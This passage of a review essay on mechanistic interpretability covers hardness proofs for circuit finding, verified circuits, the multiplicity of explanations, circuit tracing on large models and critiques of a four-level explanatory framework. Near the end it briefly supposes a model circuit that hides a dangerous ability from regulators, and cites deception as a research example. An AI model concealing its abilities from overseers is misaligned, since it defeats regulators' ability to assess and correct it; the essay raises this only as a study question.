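Keeping the network shallow doesn't help, because the network in the proof has only four layers, however many people it represents. Accepting approximate answers doesn't help much either. For the first four tasks, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. They also ruled out methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer but take longer as that percentage shrinks, and three kinds of probabilistic method. For the smallest sufficient circuit, these results don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

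The sixth task in the table is tractable because it requires only a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains one neuron that is certainly essential and possibly many that are useless. The whole network reproduces its own output and an empty network does not, so if a researcher removes neurons in a fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range of possible removals finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The method tests components one at a time and deletes those whose removal changes the behaviour little. Their argument would explain why its circuits can be informative and still contain unnecessary parts.

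Adolfi and colleagues also proved that finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder. They think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on test data but fails elsewhere. These illusions may often arise simply because researchers tested too few kinds of input.

These proofs answer the objection about access because they show that the task is intractable even for a researcher who has every weight. They do not show that researchers should work top-down instead, since Adolfi and colleagues point to earlier proofs that top-down theorising about the mind faces similar barriers. Their practical suggestion, which is close to the framework's, is to look for circuits with the help of intermediate descriptions such as key-value memories.

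### Worst cases and trained networks

Every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people care about may be easy. Nobody would train the network in the proof, and training might produce networks with a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle and give redundancy as an example, but add that researchers would need to characterise such a structure before they could design algorithms that use it explicitly. They think the experiments so far are evidence against this possibility, since existing methods often disagree with one another or return circuits that fail further tests. This evidence is indirect, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

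They also identify a way around the difficulty for several of the single-input searches. These are NP-complete, so a researcher can translate them into SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. SAT is just as hard in the worst case, but engineers have spent decades building programs that often solve large practical examples.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested what is achievable on trained networks. They used a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous region. By joining a network to a copy of its circuit, they could prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount in that region. They tried this on image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs.

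For comparison, they ran the same greedy search but checked each circuit only on sampled inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 46.5% of those circuits stayed faithful across the whole region, and on the other three datasets between 9.5% and 27.6% did. With the verifier, all of the circuits were faithful across the region by construction. The verified circuits were slightly larger, at about 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

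Hadad and colleagues also showed why "minimal" needs a careful definition. Suppose three components compute *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the output is their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. The two copies of *x*<sub>1</sub> cancel, so the output is *x*<sub>2</sub>. The circuit looks minimal because removing any one component breaks it, but the first component alone would be enough. Under certain conditions, adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and a greedy search then won't stop at a circuit that contains a smaller faithful one.

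Even then, the search may miss a smaller circuit made of different components. Hadad and colleagues therefore calculated a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit, using a solver for another NP-complete problem. In some runs the greedy circuit matched this bound, so it was provably the smallest. Worst-case hardness did not prevent success in those runs. However, the networks were small, and in some the components were whole image filters, not neurons. Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

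### The assumptions behind the proofs

All these hardness results are conditional. The basic ones assume that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution. This is still an open question. The results about shallow networks and other restrictions assume that FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this means that no method can find *k* mutual acquaintances among *n* people in a number of steps of the form

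$$f(k) \cdot n^c$$

where the exponent *c* stays the same however large *k* becomes. The results on probabilistic methods rest on further conjectures about complexity classes.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was refuted in October 2026, but it is not one of the two main assumptions. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Under ETH, solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2<sup>δ*n*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October. A day later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both refutations are algorithms for 3-SAT in which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

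The theorems on circuits therefore stand as stated, but they have lost some support. ETH implies that FPT ≠ W[1], so anyone who believed FPT ≠ W[1] because of ETH now needs another reason, although the refutation of ETH does not show that the two classes are equal. P ≠ NP also rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems. The stronger claim that these problems take truly exponential time usually rested on ETH.

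None of this makes circuits easier to find in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Many explanations for one network

Trained networks may contain many spare copies of the same mechanism. This would make a working circuit easier to find but leave the researcher with many to choose from. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the field's usual tests. They call an explanation identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

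Their main example is a network that computes XOR from two inputs, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It is small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if, with everything else removed, its error was zero:

$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs on which circuit and network agree}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

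The same neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. A researcher who sets the threshold between 0 and 1 will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who sets it between 1 and 2 will call it an AND gate, and both interpretations fit the activations perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Because this test uses causal interventions,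 the ambiguity does not come only from relying on correlations.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that.

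These totals overstate how many serious rivals there are. A perfect circuit does not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless neuron to one creates another. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which is reasonable if the goal is to edit the network but less so if the goal is to understand how it computes XOR. But they report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not single one out, and the two algorithms that both matched perfectly are conflicting accounts of the computation.

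Besides logic gates, Méloux and colleagues studied a network that classifies handwritten zeros and ones. Its first layers have 784, 128 and 128 units, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They could list circuits only in the final part, from the first three-neuron layer to the output, where they found 3,209. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers to form a circuit for the full network, so the full network also has at least 3,209. This shows that the ambiguity also occurs with image data. It is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network.

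These results support Vilas and colleagues' complaint that the field's standards of explanation are too weak. If at most one of thousands of incompatible explanations is correct, a test that they all pass is not severe. Méloux and colleagues recommend the framework as a promising approach, since an explanation that satisfies many different criteria is more trustworthy. But they did not test how many of the explanations would meet the extra criteria.

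Some of the criteria would not help here. Describing the network at several levels would not reduce the number of remaining explanations, because all of them give XOR as the computational problem and each already specifies an algorithm and its location. Requiring invariance might reduce it, because a researcher could retrain the network from different random starting points and keep only the explanations that recur. This experiment would take little compute on networks of this size. If thousands of explanations still remained, the framework would need stronger criteria, or its supporters would have to accept that some networks have no single correct explanation.

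Méloux and colleagues take that last possibility seriously. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a model may not care which explanation is true. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way in a new situation, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others.

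### Bottom-up work on large models

Vilas and colleagues doubted that methods developed on small networks and simple tasks would extend to the systems people care about. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a largely bottom-up method, circuit tracing, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute is made of millions of features, only a few of which are active on any one prompt, and many have a meaning a person can recognise. For a single prompt, they then graphed how strongly each active feature drives the others and the output.

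In one of their examples, a two-step version of factual recall, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine step-by-step recall with a shortcut.

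This is much better evidence than locating a layer that matters, because it identifies the intermediate step and tests it with an intervention whose result the researchers could predict. It also fits the framework better than the label "bottom-up" suggests, because although the researchers didn't set up the substitute network to find states, they chose a prompt whose two steps they already knew and grouped the features by meaning themselves.

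The graphs produced by circuit tracing take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model moves information from one token to another. The substitute model also reproduces the original only approximately. The Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a single graph cannot account for a capacity that the model uses across many prompts.

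Cost is a further obstacle when researchers want one circuit for a whole task. If two places in a model have 16,000 features each, there are 256 million possible connections between them, far too many to test one at a time. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. They record the activations on many inputs and predict each component from earlier ones, using as few connections as possible:

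$$\min_A \; \lVert X - A^{\top} X \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here *X* contains the recorded activations and *A* the strengths of the connections. The first term penalises bad predictions, the second penalises connections so that most become zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Yin and colleagues recovered the known circuits in 16 artificial cases and one real task about as accurately as the best intervention-based methods, using a fraction of the computation. They also applied the method to models with up to nine billion parameters. But the method assumes linear relations and finds which components predict one another, which is weaker than showing that one drives another. It also doesn't guarantee that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Researchers who rely on it alone give up the ability to intervene exactly, which is the main advantage networks have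 over brains. They could still use interventions to check the few connections the method selects.

Bottom-up methods do run on large models, so the doubt about scaling was too pessimistic on that point, but it was more accurate about how much they would explain. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems on which it could measure progress. The methods that work on the largest models still explain only some of the behaviour they are tried on, and Hadad and colleagues' proofs of faithfulness cover only small image classifiers.

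## How other researchers have used, paralleled and criticised the framework

Between August 2024 and November 2026, other researchers cited the framework of Vilas and colleagues more often than they used it. Méloux and colleagues recommended it, and Adolfi and Vilas developed its point about computational limits in their complexity papers, but only one outside group seems to have built a study around the four levels. Several others started from Marr's work and reached similar proposals, most of which kept his three levels.

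### Other ways of dividing the levels

The closest parallel is *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in August, a month after the conference. He and colleagues call the framework concurrent with and complementary to their own work, and credit it with the term "mutual constraints". They think much interpretability research so far has stayed at the implementation level, and they review methods from brain research for all three of Marr's levels. Their running example is deception. They have no separate level for primitives, so a dispute over whether an MLP layer stores facts or selects among them would belong to the same level as a dispute over the order of the steps.

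Davies and Khakzar (2024) published *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* in the same month and do not cite the framework. They compare most deep learning research to the psychology of the 1950s, when behaviourists explained conduct by stimulus and response, without reference to mental states. They also explain why Marr's levels had been of little use for trained networks. Earlier researchers had applied the levels to the training process, so "the algorithm" meant the learning algorithm. Applying them directly to a trained network shows only that its representations are its activation vectors and its algorithm is the calculation from input to output.

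Davies and Khakzar divide the middle level in two. Semantic interpretation identifies the properties a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation identifies the operations it performs on them. Vilas and colleagues divide the level differently, because their primitives include both representations and operations, as long as these are basic. In a key-value memory, the claim that a key responds to "France" is semantic for Davies and Khakzar, and the claim that the layer then adds the matching value is algorithmic. In the four-level scheme of Vilas and colleagues, both claims concern primitives. Davies and Khakzar's division is easier to apply because it doesn't require deciding what counts as basic, but it has no separate level for the discovery that many different algorithms use the same building block.

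Davies and Khakzar also report that, to their knowledge, every circuit researchers had found in a real language model by mid-2024 had required a full description of the algorithm in advance, and that truly bottom-up discovery had happened only in toy models. If so, the circuit research that Vilas and colleagues criticised for starting from the parts was already partly top-down in practice.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) differ more from Vilas and colleagues at the top level. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, they define the computational problem mainly by the training objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token. They infer that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had confirmed this by asking GPT-4 to count the letters in a list.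 It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers would have no reason to expect such errors if they defined counting as a function from lists to numbers, or factual recall as completing a triple. Vilas and colleagues do ask why a system has a capacity, but their answer for factual recall is about what users expect. Adding the training objective to the top level would let researchers predict some failures.

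Researchers also disagree about what belongs at the implementation level. Ku and colleagues discuss Chughtai's additive account of factual recall under implementation, while Vilas and colleagues adapted the same account as their algorithm. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They also mention that Allen Newell and John Anderson had separated algorithms from the "cognitive architecture" that runs them, an older idea close to the level of primitives. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the implementation as just matrix multiplication and the hardware that performs it, so in their view researchers already know essentially everything about it. On that definition, the question of which layers carry out a key-value lookup belongs to a higher level.

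Much of this is a difference of wording, but it makes results hard to compare, because two studies can both report an "algorithmic" explanation and have explained quite different things. For example, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) places feature attributions at the algorithmic level, although these only score how much each part of the input contributed to an output and do not describe any steps in the computation.

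### A classifier built to the four levels

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-ICE*, are the group that followed the template, and they did so almost heading by heading. Their subject is image classification. They take a pretrained image network, replace its final classifier with a new module, and train the result. The network has already turned the image into a grid of patches, each with its own vector. The module then works in three steps:

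1. A set of concept vectors competes for the patches, and the module updates each concept from the patches it wins.
2. The module rewrites every patch as a weighted mixture of the concepts.
3. It averages the patches and computes a score for each class.

The score of class *y* is therefore a sum over concepts:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_k w_k\,(v_k \cdot p_y)$$

Here *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average weight of concept *k* across the patches, *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is the vector that the concept contributes, and *p*<sub>*y*</sub> is the vector for the class. Anyone can see how much each concept added. For one photograph of a Brandt's cormorant, a seabird, the body-part concepts with the largest weights were black legs (0.66) and grey legs (0.31).

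Adding the module lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, a vision transformer scored 87.7% without the module and 90.3% with it when trained on human labels for the concepts. It still reached 90.1% with the module but without those labels, so the labels explain little of the gain. On ImageNet, a much larger and more general set, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 76.4%. In the other comparisons, which include an older type of network, accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

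Hong and colleagues also tested whether the weights reflect how much each concept matters. When they removed concepts in order of estimated importance, accuracy fell faster than when they removed them at random. This is reasonable evidence that the module uses its concepts as described, but it does not show how image networks work, because they designed and trained the module to add up concepts.

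They also use the levels loosely. They define the computational problem as classifying an image *by way of concepts*, but that describes part of the method and so belongs to the algorithm. Their definition takes the set of patch vectors as input, not the image, which leaves the original network unexplained even though it does most of the processing. Their "algorithmic" experiment follows the concept vectors through 50 rounds of training, so it studies learning, which Vilas and colleagues had set aside for later. The "implementation" experiment shows where in the picture each concept appears, but not which part of the network detects it. The template helped Hong and colleagues organise a design, but filling in its headings did not make their explanation meet the framework's standards.

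Explaining one capacity of a trained language model at all four levels is harder, and a search of preprints up to November 2026 found no study that does it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) still describes the available methods as giving partial explanations of processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (January 2026), a survey, lists integration with cognitive science among its future directions, as a way to get from isolated low-level analyses to explanations of whole systems. Vilas and colleagues had asked for something close to this in 2024.

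### From results to claims

The same search found no paper written to rebut the framework, though it did not cover conference reviews or online forums. The closest thing to a direct criticism is one clause in the introduction to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026). Hu, Jiang and colleagues class the framework as a "high-level conceptual" one and say that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They propose five principles and a preliminary one about measurement, which the table compares with the 2024 framework.

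| Principle | Counterpart in the framework | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Every inference depends on the measurement | The researcher's choices shape the result | Patching results can vary with how one corrupts the input and scores the output |
| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | Choose the level of abstraction deliberately | Test the unit against finer and coarser ones |
| 2. A model may contain information that it does not use | Implied by the demand for causal evidence | A separate step in the argument |
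| 3. A causal effect does not reveal a causal role | A part needs an activity | Predict what should stay the same, as well as what should change |
| 4. Roles do not reveal organisation | The algorithm, and the definition of a mechanism | Combine interventions to see which parts depend on which |
| 5. Look for what stays constant, then reconsider the unit | Invariance and mutual constraints | Treat instability as a reason to change the unit |

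Principle 3 is Vilas and colleagues' main complaint in other words. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence one region of a finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream regions, so the breakdown in singing did not show what the silenced region does.

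Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, and conclude that the model uses that property. Principle 2 addresses this mistake. In people, an object's category can be read from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Vilas and colleagues' main example starts at a later stage, with components that already have a causal effect.

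Principles 1 and 4 add the most because they turn general advice into experiments. For principle 1, Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode a feature of the task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. Someone who had settled on single neurons as the unit of analysis would have missed this. A language model researcher could run the same check on attention heads or features.

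The example for principle 4 comes from mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of a motor area carry activity that predicts the movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both halves, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Each half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would have made it look dispensable. In ablation studies of neural networks, a component can look dispensable for the same reason, because other components compensate for its loss.

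Vilas and colleagues could reply that they did offer a rule for getting from a result to a claim, the severe test. Hu and colleagues do not discuss this rule, and they do not say how much evidence is enough to pass from one of their own principles to the next. They also do not apply all the principles to any one network. Their "logic" is a list of good questions in a sensible order, hardly more formal than the framework it is meant to improve on.

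Even so, the criticism is partly right. The four levels describe what a finished explanation contains, but a researcher with one patching result needs to know how much that result shows. Hu and colleagues' list makes this quick to check. For example, causal tracing of a fact establishes a causal effect but not a role. Hu and colleagues also cover a use that the framework leaves out, in which scientists train a model on data from their field and study its mechanisms to form hypotheses about the world. They insist that such hypotheses need independent evidence, because the model may reach the same predictions through a different mechanism.

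### Choosing between rival explanations

Neither list says which of two explanations to prefer when both pass the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a real case of this, in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. They collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and give many of them a formula. One virtue that they think interpretability researchers neglect is co-explanation:

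$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Co-explanation measures how much better explanation *E* accounts for the observations together than one at a time. Suppose that, under *E*, two of a model's answers depend on one mechanism, which works half the time. Each answer is then right with probability 1/2, and both are right with probability 1/2. If the answers depended on two independent mechanisms that each worked half the time, both would be right with probability 1/4. If both answers are right, the ratio of these joint probabilities is 2, or one bit of co-explanation. An account of factual recall that covers many subject areas with one mechanism would gain co-explanation in the same way. Vilas and colleagues' demand for invariance has a similar aim.

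Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score, where *k* measures complexity:

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network shows the limits of this criterion. Every perfect circuit in that network predicts the outputs with certainty, so the score's first term is zero for all of them and only complexity can separate them. Simplicity did not single out one circuit, so the virtues would probably narrow the candidates without reducing them to one.

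In their other paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model does have a single best explanation, which is its own internal computation. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than matching the outputs, but it does not show which of Méloux's logic-gate readings is right, because they all fit the activations too.

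Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a network has one true decomposition. Their example is feature splitting, where researchers breaking activations down into features get finer or coarser ones depending on their settings. Many researchers treat this as a sign that the method has not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They point out that biologists describe cells, organs and organisms without asking which is the real level. Their view fits the framework's advice to match the level of abstraction to the question, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition of primitives as parts without which a capacity cannot occur.

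Williams and colleagues cite Vilas and colleagues' paper among works that contrast a model's "inner" workings with its behaviour, and they call this contrast "at best, misleading". Researchers learn from behaviour what needs explaining, and they can use patterns of error to rule out candidate mechanisms. This criticism applies to the framework's name more than its content, because Vilas and colleagues start from a capacity and want explanations to cover failures. Poeppel had also argued in 2017 for studying behaviour first.

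Williams and colleagues' discussion of deception is more useful, because it shows how hard the top level can be to specify. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and it is controversial whether language models have intentions. Deception, the example He and colleagues use, therefore lacks the agreed definition that made factual recall a convenient example. The definition also affects what a developer should do with a finding. A circuit that hides a dangerous ability from regulators and one that withholds a public figure's home address both suppress information, but they would remove the first and keep the second.

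### Studying models without mechanisms

Some critics would give up most of this work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following single molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a model that takes up terabytes to a paragraph without losing rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the poor record of past methods. In 2023, DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would move resources to representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them to change how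 a model behaves.

They share Vilas and colleagues' preference for working from the top down, and the Chinchilla result is the kind of failure that testing with varied prompts, as the framework requires, should expose. But their argument about size concerns explanations of a whole model, while the framework is meant to explain one capacity at a time, and such an explanation could be much shorter. Their alternative also has a weakness that Vilas and colleagues criticised in 2024. If strengthening a pattern changes a model's honesty, the pattern has a causal effect, but its role is still unknown, as with the heads that Wang and Veitch edited.

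Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, make a milder case for studying models from the outside. They say that researchers discovered abilities such as step-by-step reasoning by trying out prompts, while interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already held. They regard the two approaches as complementary. The framework's top level needs a careful description of what a model can do and where it fails, which prompting experiments could supply.
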